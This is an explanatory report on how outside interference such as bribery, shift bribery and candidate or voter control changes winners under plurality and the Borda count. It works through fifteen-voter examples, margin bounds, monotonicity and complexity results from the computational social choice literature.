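# Plurality and the Borda count under outside interference: how moving a candidate on the ballots changes the winner

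## What is a scoring rule, and how can an outsider try to change its result?

A scoring rule is a method of electing one winner from ranked ballots. Each voter lists the candidates from most to least preferred, each place on the list carries a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. The best-known scoring rule is plurality, which gives one point for a first place and nothing for any other. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a candidate one point for every rival lower on the ballot. Both rules belong to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

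Much of that theory takes the ballots as given. Since around 1990, researchers in computational social choice, which combines the theory with computer science, have also asked what happens when someone, such as a campaign with money to spend or an official who decides who may stand, tries to change the result. The effect depends largely on the voting rule. Under plurality, a candidate who climbs from last place to second on a thousand ballots gains no points, while under the Borda count the same climb can decide the election.

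### Ballots, points and equivalent rules

A ballot is one voter's complete ranking of the candidates, and a profile is the collection of all ballots in an election. With m candidates, a scoring rule is defined by a scoring vector of m numbers, (α₁, α₂, ..., αₘ), which never increase from left to right. A candidate gets αᵢ points from every ballot that ranks the candidate in position i. Plurality has the vector (1, 0, ..., 0) and the Borda count has (m−1, m−2, ..., 1, 0). Two other common scoring rules are k-approval, which gives one point to each of the top k candidates on a ballot, and veto, which gives one point to every candidate except the last, so each voter in effect votes against a single candidate.

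Different vectors can describe the same rule. Suppose n voters cast ballots, and the official who counts them replaces every αᵢ by aαᵢ + b, where a is positive. A candidate who had S points now has aS + nb, because each of the n ballots contributes the extra b exactly once. The term nb is the same for everybody. The difference between two candidates with S and T points therefore becomes a(S − T), which has the same sign as before, and the order of finish cannot change. (The argument needs complete ballots. If a voter could list two candidates out of five and leave the rest with nothing, only those two would receive the constant.)

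In *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014) put each vector of whole numbers into a standard form by subtracting the last entry from every entry and then dividing by the greatest common factor of the results. They show that two vectors elect the same winners in every election exactly when their standard forms agree. So (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) are all the Borda count for three candidates, whereas (2, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1, 0) are different rules that elect different winners in at least one election.

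Other papers use a scale that runs from 1 down to 0. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) does this, so its Borda count for three candidates is (1, ½, 0). The choice of scale doesn't change the winner, but it does change the margin, which is the difference in points between two candidates. A Borda lead of 5 points under (2, 1, 0) is a lead of 2½ under (1, ½, 0), so raw margins can be compared across rules only if the rules are put on a common scale.

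### An election with fifteen voters

Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, gives an example in which fifteen people choose between milk (A), beer (B) and wine (C). Six voters rank the drinks ACB, meaning A first, C second and B last. Five rank them BCA and four rank them CBA.

| Candidate | Plurality (1, 0, 0) | Borda (2, 1, 0) | Veto (1, 1, 0) | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
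| A | 6 | 12 | 6 | loses 6:9 to B and 6:9 to C |
| B | 5 | 14 | 9 | beats A 9:6, loses 5:10 to C |
| C | 4 | 19 | 15 | beats A 9:6 and B 10:5 |

Plurality elects A and puts C last. The Borda count elects C and puts A last, a complete reversal from the same ballots.

Let first place be worth 1 point, last place 0 and second place some value s from 0 to 1. The rule is plurality at s = 0, the Borda count at s = ½ and veto at s = 1. A has 6 points, B has 5 + 4s and C has 4 + 11s. As s increases, C overtakes B at 1/7 and A at 2/11, and B overtakes A at 1/4. After that, the order remains C, B, A. Including the ties at these three values, there are seven different orders of finish, the same seven that Saari lists. The winner changes only once, at s = 2/11, where A and C tie. A wins if second place is worth less than about 18 per cent of first place, and C wins if it is worth more.

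The Pacific island state of Nauru elects its parliament by Dowdall voting, which awards points of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. For three candidates, subtracting ⅓ and rescaling turns these points into (1, ¼, 0), which is exactly the last crossing point. Counting the fifteen ballots with Nauru's points confirms this, giving C 9½ points and A and B 9 each.

Saari argues for the Borda count and chose an example that makes plurality look bad, so the example deserves some suspicion. But scoring rules disagree in many other cases too. Saari cites an earlier calculation, made with Tataru, in which 69 per cent of three-candidate profiles produce at least three different orders of finish as the points vary. That figure assumes voters drawn at random, unlike real electorates, and it counts any change in the order, even when the winner stays the same.

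### The Condorcet winner

The last column of the table uses a different test, which compares candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate whom a majority of voters prefers to each rival in these comparisons. C is the Condorcet winner here. A, the plurality winner, is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every such comparison.

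A candidate's Borda total equals the number of votes the candidate would collect over all head-to-head contests, because each ballot gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below. Here the totals are 9 + 10 = 19 for C, 9 + 5 = 14 for B and 6 + 6 = 12 for A. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes in each of m − 1 contests, so it must finish above the average total, n(m − 1)/2, which here is 15. A Condorcet loser must finish below it. The Borda count can therefore never place the Condorcet loser ahead of the Condorcet winner, and Saari notes that this is true of no other scoring rule.

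The Borda count does not always elect the Condorcet winner. If three voters rank ABC and two rank BCA, then A beats each rival by 3 to 2, but the Borda totals are A 6, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. Plurality elects A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the disagreement over whether A or B deserves to win such an election back to Borda and Condorcet themselves. The fifteen-voter election avoids this dispute because both men would have chosen C.

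Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025), a survey, includes an example with twelve voters and four candidates. Majorities of 7 to 5 prefer Anna to David, David to Belle, and Belle to Anna, while Chris loses to both Belle and David. David wins under plurality with five first places. Under the Borda count, Belle and David tie with 19 points each.

### Two ways to treat a tie

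When candidates tie, as Belle and David do, whether they count as winners depends on the convention used. Under the sole-winner convention, which the literature calls the unique-winner model, a candidate must finish alone in first place to win. Under the joint-winner convention, or nonunique-winner model, a candidate who ties for first place also wins.

Suppose one of the six ACB voters in the drinks election stays at home. Plurality now gives A 5, B 5 and C 4. Somebody who wanted B to win has succeeded under the joint-winner convention but failed under the sole-winner convention. Somebody who only wanted to stop A has succeeded under the sole-winner convention, because A no longer wins alone, but failed under the joint-winner convention, because A is still among the winners. The two conventions often differ by a single vote, but with fifteen voters that can decide whether the interference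 succeeds.

### What an outside party may change

The outside party is anyone who tries to change the result without relying on a vote of their own. Papers use the terms chair, briber or attacker, depending on the method. The usual models assume that this party knows all the ballots in advance, whereas a real campaign has only polls and guesses. An attack that fails even with perfect information is very likely to fail without it, but an attack that succeeds in these models may not be feasible in practice.

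The most direct method is to change voters' rankings. *Control and Bribery in Voting* (2016), a handbook chapter, defines bribery as a problem in which the candidates and voters stay the same and an outside agent pays voters to vote differently. The payment can also represent an hour of honest canvassing, and the chapter notes that many interpretations of these problems are benign. However, a campaign can rarely dictate a voter's whole ranking. *Shift Bribery over Social Networks* (2025) describes a more realistic version in which the campaign persuades voters to place one candidate somewhat higher. This change is called a shift. Only the target candidate, whom the outsider wants to see win or lose, moves, and the others keep their relative order. Raising A by one place turns BCA into BAC, and raising it by two turns BCA into ABC. A shift of one place is an adjacent swap, which exchanges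 two neighbouring candidates on one ballot.

Alternatively, the outside party can leave every ranking alone and change who takes part. This is control in the narrow technical sense, and it includes adding or removing candidates or voters, and splitting either group into preliminary contests. Splitting the voters is a rough model of gerrymandering. If a candidate withdraws, the others keep their order on each ballot, so without B the ballot ACB becomes AC. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give get-out-the-vote drives as the everyday example of adding voters, and they cite Ralph Nader's part in two American presidential elections as an example of how the list of candidates also matters.

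The third possibility is coalitional manipulation, in which a group of voters decides to misreport its rankings to get a winner whom all its members prefer. The four CBA voters in the drinks election could do this under plurality by submitting BCA. B would then have 9 first places against 6 for A, and all four prefer B to A. An outsider may well organise such a group, but its membership is fixed in advance and it holds together only because each member prefers the new result, whereas a briber chooses which voters to approach and compensates them for changing their ballots.

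A newer group of papers uses the word "control" for the first of these methods, which is persuasion in the narrow terms above. *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) began this line of work. In its model, the attacker sends a message to a few people in a social network, the message spreads from friend to friend, and each voter it influences moves the target candidate by one place. Nobody enters or leaves the election. *Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules* (Corò, Cruciani and colleagues, 2019) allows moves of several places and covers any scoring rule. *Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo, 2020) uses the same term for elections with more than one winner.

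### Making a candidate win, or stopping one

An outside party with a constructive aim wants the target candidate to win. One with a destructive aim wants to stop the target from winning, no matter who wins instead. Wilder and Vorobeychik observe that this difference disappears with two candidates, since stopping one means electing the other. With three candidates, as in the drinks election, a campaign against A can back B or C, whichever is easier, while a campaign for B has to get B past both rivals.

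Wilder and Vorobeychik count every tie as a failure for the attacker. This matches the sole-winner convention for constructive attacks and the joint-winner convention for destructive ones, where a target candidate who shares first place has not yet lost. They add that the choice does not affect their results.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of control in 1992 with *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, which dealt with constructive aims under plurality and under Condorcet's test. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later added destructive aims. The list has since grown considerably, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 standard types of control. Of these, 20 come from five ways of adding or removing candidates or voters, each with two aims and two conventions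 for ties. The other 24 come from various ways of splitting the election.

Not all 44 types are distinct. Earlier work had found seven pairs that coincide under every voting rule, meaning that one attack can succeed exactly when the other can. Chavrimootoo and colleagues prove that no constructive type coincides with a destructive one under any voting rule. The proof needs only an election with one candidate, one voter and nothing for the attacker to change. If the candidate wins, only the constructive aim is met, and if the rule elects nobody, only the destructive aim is met.

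### How hard is it to find a successful attack?

An attack can exist without anyone being able to find it. With a thousand voters, there are about eight trillion ways to choose five to bribe, and the briber must also decide what to ask of them. Three years before their paper on control, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) saw this difficulty as a possible defence. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* presents a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute but which is computationally hard to manipulate, even for a voter who knows everyone else's preferences. It also notes that many standard rules lack this protection.

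Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that fast methods can solve. The class NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. For example, it may be hard to find five voters whose bribery makes B win, but given their names and new ballots, anyone can recount the votes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No method can solve an NP-hard problem fast on all inputs unless P = NP, and whether P = NP is still unknown. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP.

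The literature on control adds three terms to these. A rule is immune to an attack if the attack can never succeed, vulnerable if a fast method decides whether a given attack can succeed, and resistant if that question is NP-hard. Resistance is a weaker guarantee than the word suggests, because NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and the particular profile an attacker faces may be easy. NP-hardness also concerns exact answers. Wilder and Vorobeychik prove their problems NP-hard, but in their experiments simple methods often come close to the best possible attack.

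Those simple methods are approximation algorithms. An approximation ratio of 0.63 means that the method always achieves at least 63 per cent of what the best solution would achieve. This ratio, common in work on social influence, is 1 − 1/e, with e ≈ 2.718. Corò and colleagues achieve it for the target candidate's expected score, and a third of it, about 0.21, for the expected improvement in the target candidate's margin over the strongest rival. The target candidate can still lose despite such a guarantee. For example, if the candidate trails by 30 points and the best plan would gain 100, a method with ratio 0.21 guarantees only an average gain of at least 21.

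Some NP-hard problems are manageable because the running time grows steeply only with one quantity that tends to be small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if some method solves it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. Making a target candidate win under plurality by removing other candidates is NP-hard, according to *Control in Computational Social Choice*. But with ten candidates there are only 2⁹ = 512 sets of rivals to remove, and the outside party can recount the ballots for each of them. Doubling the number of voters doubles the work, while with 41 candidates the same approach would need more than a trillion recounts. Trying every group of five voters to bribe scales worse with the number of voters, since doubling the electorate multiplies the number of groups by about 32. This search is not a fixed-parameter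 method for the number of bribed voters, because that number appears in the exponent of the electorate's size.

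## What happens to the scores when a candidate moves on one ballot?

Under a scoring rule, each ballot adds its points to the totals regardless of what the other ballots contain. If an outsider changes the rankings on fifty ballots, by whatever means, the effect on the totals is the sum of the effects of the fifty changes. It is therefore enough to work out what a change does on a single ballot.

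### Points gained and points lost

When a shift moves a candidate from position j on a ballot up to position i, each candidate from position i to position j − 1 drops one place, and the candidates above position i and below position j stay where they were (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019, *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*).

With the scoring vector (α₁, ..., αₘ), a candidate who moves up from position j to position i gains αᵢ − αⱼ points. Each candidate passed at position r drops one place and loses αᵣ − αᵣ₊₁. These losses add up to αᵢ − αⱼ, so the total number of points stays the same. The mover's margin grows by (αᵢ − αⱼ) + (αᵣ − αᵣ₊₁) over a candidate passed at position r, and by αᵢ − αⱼ over anyone else.

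Under the Borda count, neighbouring places always differ by one point. A rise of k places gives the mover k points and costs each of the k candidates passed one point. The mover therefore gains k + 1 on a rival whom it passes and k on every other rival. An adjacent swap changes the margin between the two candidates by 2, and as Faliszewski and colleagues note, no single step can do more than that. It follows that five steps up one ballot gain at most 6 points on a particular rival, while one step past that rival on each of five ballots gains 10. (Which steps an outsider can afford depends on what the voters charge for them.)

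Plurality gives a point only for first place, so moving a candidate up a ballot changes no scores unless the candidate reaches first place. In that case, the candidate gains one point, the candidate previously in first place loses one, and the other scores stay the same.

Most other scoring rules lie between these two patterns. In the Eurovision Song Contest, a song gets 12 points for first place in a ranking, 10 for second, then 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 for tenth. Moving a song from twentieth to eleventh adds nothing, moving it from eleventh to tenth adds one point, and moving it from second to first adds two. In Nauru, where the points are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, moving a candidate up from position i + 1 to position i adds 1/(i(i + 1)) points, so the top step is worth ½, the next ⅙ and the one after that 1/12.

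### Two changes to the drinks election

In the fifteen-voter election, with six ACB ballots, five BCA and four CBA, A wins under plurality and C wins under the Borda count. An outsider who wants B to win can try several methods.

| Change to the ballots | Plurality: A, B, C | Borda: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | **6**, 5, 4 | 12, 14, **19** |
| Three ACB ballots become ABC | **6**, 5, 4 | 12, **17**, 16 |
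| Two CBA ballots become BCA | 6, **7**, 2 | 12, 16, **17** |
| One ACB ballot becomes BAC | 5, **6**, 4 | 11, 16, **18** |

Changing three ACB ballots to ABC makes B the Borda winner. B starts 5 points behind C, and each swap closes the gap by 2, so B is still one point behind after two swaps and one point ahead after the third. The plurality count would stay at 6, 5 and 4 even if all six of A's supporters moved B into second place.

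Changing two CBA ballots to BCA has the opposite result. B takes two first places from C and wins under plurality by 7 to 6. Under the Borda count, each changed ballot again gives B one point and takes one from C, so two changes reduce C's lead over B from 5 points to 1, and a third would put B ahead. Any three of the ten ballots that rank C just above B would work, because passing C has the same effect on the Borda margin between them at the top of a ballot as at the bottom.

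The plurality contest is between B and A, and the number of ballots B needs depends on whose first place it takes. B gains only one vote on A when it takes a first place from C, so it needs two such ballots to win outright. It needs only one ballot if it takes the first place from A, because A loses a vote as B gains one. But on an ACB ballot, B has to move up two places to reach first.

After the three swaps between second and third place, B beats C by 8 to 7 and A by 9 to 6, so B becomes the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner. After the two swaps at the top, plurality elects B even though C still beats both rivals head to head. In this election, the Borda count therefore responds to a change in majority preference that does not affect the plurality scores, but an outsider can exploit that responsiveness.

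### The most that one ballot can do

The rival is the candidate the target has to overtake. Under plurality, the best ballot for the outsider to change is one that ranks the rival first. Moving the target to the top of that ballot takes one point from the rival and gives one to the target. This raises the target's margin over the rival by 2, the largest change possible from rewriting a single ballot.

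Under the Borda count, how much one ballot can change the target's margin over a rival depends on what the outsider may alter. If the outsider may move only the target, the largest change comes from lifting it from last place to first. The target gains m − 1 points and the rival it passes loses one, so the margin changes by m. If the outsider may also lower the rival, they can swap the two on a ballot that had the rival first and the target last. The ballot's contribution to the margin then goes from −(m − 1) to m − 1, a change of 2(m − 1). With ten candidates, the two limits are 10 and 18.

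For a general scoring vector, completely rewriting a ballot can change the target's margin over a rival by up to 2(α₁ − αₘ). Moving only the target can change it by up to α₁ − αₘ plus the largest difference between two neighbouring places. Under plurality the two limits are equal, because a rival who drops from first place to second loses its only point on that ballot. Under the Borda count, the same drop takes away just one of the rival's points. A campaign that can only raise its own candidate therefore has, under Borda, 75 per cent of the power of a complete rewrite with three candidates, 56 per cent with ten, and little more than half with very many.

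The largest changes require a voter who ranks the rival first and the target at or near the bottom, and such a voter may be the hardest to win over. A voter who already prefers the target to the rival can change the margin less. In *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson split the effect of this second voter's insincere ballot into the target's gain from rising to the top and the rival's loss from falling to the bottom. Their formula implies that, with m candidates, such a voter can add at most 1 to the margin under plurality and m − 2 under the Borda count.

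### Putting the two rules on one scale

With ten candidates, changing one ballot can shift the margin between two candidates by up to 2 points under plurality and up to 18 under the Borda count. These limits depend on each rule's point scale, so they don't show that a Borda ballot is nine times as powerful. If plurality gave nine points for a first place, its limit would also be 18.

Pritchard and Wilson scale every rule so that first place scores 1 and last place scores 0. On this scale, completely rewriting a ballot shifts the margin between the target and the rival by 2 under any scoring rule. This comparison is fair but not very informative, because it ignores how large the margins tend to be under each rule. With twenty candidates, nine out of ten random plurality ballots put neither the target nor the rival first and so don't affect the margin between them, while every Borda ballot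 does.

A more useful unit is the margin that chance alone would produce. Suppose a voter picks one of the m! possible rankings uniformly at random, and let D be the target's points minus the rival's on that ballot. The average of D is zero because the two candidates are interchangeable. Its standard deviation, the square root of the average of D², measures the typical size of the points gap between them on one ballot.

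Under plurality, D is 1 if the target comes first, −1 if the rival does, and 0 otherwise. The first two cases each have probability 1/m, so the average of D² is 2/m. Under the Borda count, D is the signed distance between the two candidates on the ballot. A distance of d has probability 2(m − d)/(m(m − 1)), and summing d² times this probability over d from 1 to m − 1 gives an average D² of m(m + 1)/6. The standard deviations are therefore √(2/m) and √(m(m + 1)/6). Both match Pritchard and Wilson's formula for all scoring vectors. If the points in the vector have variance σ², then two candidates' points on a random ballot have covariance −σ²/(m − 1), and the variance of D is 2σ²m/(m − 1).

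The table shows the effect of each change divided by the standard deviation for its rule. This comparison is this report's own calculation; Pritchard and Wilson give only the variance.

| Candidates | Plurality: complete rewrite, or swap of target and rival at the top | Borda: complete rewrite | Borda: only the target moves | Borda: swap of target and rival anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
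| 5 | 3.16 | 3.58 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 4.20 | 2.34 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 6.32 | 4.54 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

With ten candidates, the apparent ninefold advantage of the Borda ballot disappears when the effect is measured in standard deviations. Completely rewriting a ballot is worth about 4.5 standard deviations under plurality and 4.2 under the Borda count. As the number of candidates, m, grows, the plurality figure increases without limit, as √(2m), while the Borda figure stays below 4.9. The plurality figure overtakes the Borda figure when the number of candidates rises from eight to nine.

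Adjacent swaps separate the two rules much more clearly. Swapping the target and rival in the top two places is worth 4.5 deviations under plurality, nearly ten times the 0.47 that swapping them in any two adjacent places is worth under the Borda count. Under plurality, an adjacent swap anywhere else on the ballot is worth nothing. The contrast doesn't depend on the choice of unit, since the top swap is still worth nine times as much under plurality on the scale from 1 to 0.

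Suppose the outsider can't choose where the two candidates stand on the ballot, and the two are equally likely to occupy any of the nine pairs of neighbouring places. The average plurality swap is then worth 4.47/9, or about 0.50 deviations, which is close to the Borda figure. Adjacent swaps have roughly the same total effect under both rules, but under plurality all of it comes from swaps between first and second place, while the Borda count spreads it evenly. An outsider who knows which ballots have the target and rival in the top two places therefore has a great advantage under plurality over random errors, which aren't targeted at those ballots.

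With ten candidates and 10,000 random ballots, the standard deviation of the margin is √10,000 = 100 times that of one ballot, or about 45 votes under plurality and 428 points under the Borda count. Completely rewriting ten ballots changes the margin by up to 20 votes or 180 points, a little over 0.4 standard deviations under either rule. The standard deviation is used here to compare the two rules, and it doesn't predict how close a real election will be, because real voters do not choose their rankings at random and a popular candidate's lead grows in proportion to the electorate, not to its square root.

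*The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (1985) addresses the same question more directly by measuring, also with random voters, how readily the winner changes when one voter's ranking does. It finds the Borda count more sensitive than plurality for every number of voters and candidates, and both rules more sensitive when there are more candidates. The table's results for complete rewrites agree with that ranking of the two rules up to eight candidates and contradict it from nine onwards. The two measures differ slightly, though, because the table covers one pair of candidates and assumes that a ballot with the greatest possible effect exists, while the 1985 paper measures changes in the winner.

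### Raising a candidate cannot hurt that candidate

A voting rule is monotonic if moving a candidate up on the ballots never hurts that candidate. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) states this for both ways of treating ties. A sole winner who rises must remain the sole winner, and a joint winner who rises must remain among the winners.

Every scoring rule meets both conditions, as the shift formula shows. A candidate who moves up gains αᵢ − αⱼ points, which can't be negative because points never increase down the ballot. No other candidate gains points, so the moving candidate's margin over each rival grows or stays the same. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) describes monotonicity as easy to satisfy for rules that elect one winner but demanding for rules that elect several.

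Under some well-known single-winner rules, moving a candidate up on some ballots can make that candidate lose. One such rule is the Alternative Vote, which repeatedly excludes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes that candidate's ballots to the next choice. *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (Woodall, 1994) gives an example with 25 voters, of whom ten rank ABC, eight BCA and seven CAB. C is excluded first, C's ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 17 to 8. If two of the BCA voters switch to ABC, moving A from last to first, B has only six first places and is excluded before C. B's ballots then pass to C, who beats A by 13 to 12.

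A wins under both plurality and the Borda count before and after the same change. Its plurality score rises from 10 votes to 12, and the Borda totals go from A 27, B 26, C 22 to A 31, B 24, C 20.

This simplifies an outsider's task, because a constructive campaign that can only raise its target cannot hurt the target by raising it too far. If the target still loses when it is at the top of every ballot the campaign can change, no smaller set of shifts on those ballots will make it win. Likewise, a destructive campaign that lowers its target cannot accidentally help it.

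Monotonicity guarantees only that moving up a ballot does not hurt the candidate who moves. Suppose A has 6 first-place votes, B has 5 and C has 2, and a campaign for C persuades two of A's supporters to put C first. A and C now have 4 votes each, and B wins with 5. The campaign did not hurt C, who was losing anyway, but it changed the winner from A to B without ever mentioning B to voters. The same can happen under the Borda count, because the leader loses a point on every ballot where the candidate moving up passes the leader.

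### Changes below a voter's favourite

Plurality and the Borda count differ on a further property, later-no-harm, which concerns the lower part of the ballot. A rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding lower choices to a ballot can never hurt a candidate already listed on it. Woodall, who introduced the term, had in mind ballots that may leave candidates out. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, add a version that also makes sense for complete ballots, in which reordering the candidates below a given candidate must not cause that candidate to lose.

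Plurality satisfies both versions, since it ignores everything below first place. Woodall (1996) points out in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* that this holds only if officials don't use the lower places to break ties. If they settled a tie for first by counting second places, A's supporters could hurt A by ranking B second.

Under the Borda count, a candidate's own supporters can make it lose just by changing how they rank the other candidates. This failure can occur with only five voters. If three rank ACB and two rank BCA, A gets 6 points, C 5 and B 4, so A wins. If A's three supporters then decide that they prefer B to C and vote ABC, A still has 6 points, but B now has 7 and wins, even though three of the five voters still rank A first.

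An outsider who wants to stop A can use this under the Borda count by persuading A's supporters to change how they rank the other two candidates, about whom they may have no strong feelings. Under plurality, the outsider has to persuade them to abandon A. In the drinks election, the three ACB voters who made B the Borda winner kept A in first place throughout.

The failure doesn't depend on Borda's particular points. Suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place s and last place 0, and that the three voters rank ABC and the other two rank BCA. A has 3 points and B has 2 + 3s, so B wins whenever s is greater than ⅓. Nauru's points correspond to s = ¼ for three candidates and would still elect A. But if five voters rank ABC and four rank BCA, Nauru's points give B 5¼ and A 5, whereas A would beat B by 5 to 4 if the five ranked C second. Woodall makes the general point with just over half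 the voters ranking ABC and just under half ranking BCA. The closer the split, the less second place has to be worth for B to win.

Where voters may leave candidates off the ballot, the winner can depend on how officials score the blanks. Lieberman and Jones compare a "pessimistic" count, which gives unlisted candidates nothing, with an "optimistic" one, which scores each of them as if it came next on the ballot. Suppose A's three supporters list only A. Under the pessimistic count, A gets 6 points, B 4 and C 2, so listing only A is enough for A to win. The optimistic count gives B and C one point each from each of those ballots, so B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5. For A to win under this count, its supporters have to fill in the ballot and put B last, a tactic known as burying. Lieberman and Jones find the same pattern in elections for several seats, where voters benefit from listing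 fewer candidates under the pessimistic Borda count and from burying under the optimistic one.

They also show that moving one candidate on a single ballot can change who wins a seat. In one of their examples, five voters fill two seats from five candidates, and *a* has 11 points to *c*'s 12. A voter who ranks *a* first moves *c* from third place to last, so *c* drops to 10 points and *a* wins the seat.

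Supporters of later-no-harm value it because it lets people list a second choice without fear of hurting their first. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett, by contrast, thought the property "quite unreasonable". It also has a drawback, since Woodall proves in his 1996 article that no rule with later-no-harm can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. To find that candidate, a rule has to count a voter's preference for B over C even while A, the voter's favourite, is still in the running, and counting that preference can make A lose.

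## How cheaply can an outsider win by raising one candidate on chosen ballots?

*Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) formalizes the outsider's choice of which shifts to pay for as a problem called shift bribery. Each voter has a price for moving the target candidate up one place, two places and so on. A longer shift never costs less than a shorter one on the same ballot, and the price is infinite for any shift the voter refuses to make. The task is to find the cheapest set of shifts that makes the target win. Most of this literature uses the joint-winner convention, which counts a tie for first place as a win.

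Faliszewski and colleagues apply the same calculation to Formula 1, where each race is a ballot that ranks the drivers. If the price of moving a driver up in a race is the time by which that driver trailed the cars ahead, the lowest total price of winning is the smallest total speed-up that would have made the driver champion.

### What voters charge

In *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) sort price lists into families. With unit prices, each one-place shift costs 1 on any ballot. With convex prices, each further place on a ballot costs at least as much as the one before. With all-or-nothing prices, a voter charges a flat fee however far the target moves, so the outsider may as well move the target to the top.

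How voters charge for shifts affects which ballots are worth buying. Suppose a campaign wants B to win the Borda count in the drinks election (six ACB ballots, five BCA and four CBA). At unit prices, three one-place shifts past C cost 3, and no plan is cheaper. If every voter instead charges a flat fee of 1 however far B moves, long shifts are better value. Moving B from last to first on two ACB ballots gives B 18 points, C 17 and A 10, and costs 2 instead of the 4 it would cost at unit prices.

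### Plurality: try every winning score

Under plurality, raising the target on a ballot helps only if the target reaches first place. The only price that matters for each ballot that ranks someone else first is therefore the price of moving the target to the top. The outsider can find the cheapest plan by checking each possible final score for the target.

Suppose the target has s first places and the outsider wants it to have T. The outsider must then buy exactly T − s ballots. For each rival with more than T first places, the outsider buys the cheapest ballots among that rival's supporters, just enough to bring the rival down to T. If this takes fewer than T − s ballots, the outsider makes up the difference with the cheapest ballots left, whoever they rank first. If it takes more, that value of T is impossible. The outsider repeats this for every T up to the number of voters and keeps the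 cheapest plan.

The outsider has to check every T, because a higher score can cost less to reach than a lower one. In the drinks election, C has 4 first places, B has 5 and A has 6. Suppose A's supporters each charge 5 to put C first and B's supporters each charge 2. For C to win with 5 votes, A must drop to 5, so the outsider has to buy one of A's ballots for 5. For C to win with 6 votes, neither rival has to lose any, so the outsider can buy two of B's ballots for 4, which leaves C and A tied with 6 each.

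The problem is in P, meaning it can be solved in time polynomial in the number of voters and candidates. Elkind and colleagues show that the same holds for k-approval, where the only useful shift moves the candidate up to position k.

### The search for A under the Borda count

Under the Borda count, A is last in the drinks election with 12 points, behind B with 14 and C with 19. Suppose a campaign wants A to win and pays 1 unit each time it raises A one place on a ballot. Each such shift closes the gap to C by 2 if A passes C and by 1 otherwise. The gap is 7, so the campaign needs at least 4 shifts, and 7 are certainly enough.

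Faliszewski and colleagues add a test based on the rivals' total losses. After k one-place shifts the target has gained exactly k points, so a rival who led by more than k must have lost at least the difference. Each shift takes one point from one rival, which limits all the losses together to k. A plan with k shifts can therefore succeed only if

Σ max(0, S(c) − S(p) − k) ≤ k,

where S(p) is the target's original score and the sum runs over the rivals c. With k = 3, C would have to lose 7 − 3 = 4 points and B none, but three shifts can take away only three points. With k = 4, C would have to lose 3, which is possible.

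In this election the test only confirms the figure given by half the gap. It is much more informative when several rivals are well ahead. If ten rivals each lead the target by 10 points, half the gap gives an estimate of only five shifts, but the test shows that even nine are too few. Nine shifts raise the target by 9 points, so each of the ten rivals would still have to lose a point, and nine shifts take only nine points from rivals in total. Ten shifts are enough because the target's own gains then close the gap.

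Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because the result also depends on which ballots the campaign chooses. Each plan below uses four one-place shifts and raises A to 16 points.

| Ballots changed | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four BCA become BAC | 16 | 14 | 15 | A wins |
| Three BCA become BAC, one CBA becomes CAB | 16 | 13 | 16 | A and C tie |
| Two CBA become ACB | 16 | 12 | 17 | C wins |
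| Four CBA become CAB | 16 | 10 | 19 | C wins |

The last plan fails because all four shifts take points from B, who wasn't keeping A from winning. Since C is A's only strong rival, the campaign should instead buy shifts on ballots that rank A directly below C.

### Why many strong rivals make the problem hard

Under the Borda count, shifting the target up a ballot helps it against every rival, but only the candidates it passes lose points. When many rivals are far ahead, the outsider has to choose ballots so that the target passes each of them often enough. Elkind and colleagues use this requirement to prove that shift bribery for Borda is NP-complete, by showing that it contains exact cover by 3-sets, a known NP-complete problem. Given 3K items and a list of triples drawn from them, that problem is to decide whether some K of the triples together contain every item exactly once.

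The proof turns each item into a rival and each triple into a ballot that ranks its three rivals in the top three places, the target fourth and everyone else below. Each of these voters charges a flat fee of 1, and the outsider has a budget of K. Other ballots, all too expensive to change, adjust the totals so that every rival leads the target by exactly 3K + 1 points.

The outsider can afford K ballots, on which the target gains at most 3K points. With that gain, the target can win only if every rival loses at least one point, so every rival must appear in at least one of the purchased triples. K triples contain only 3K names, so each rival must appear exactly once. The target can therefore win if and only if an exact cover exists.

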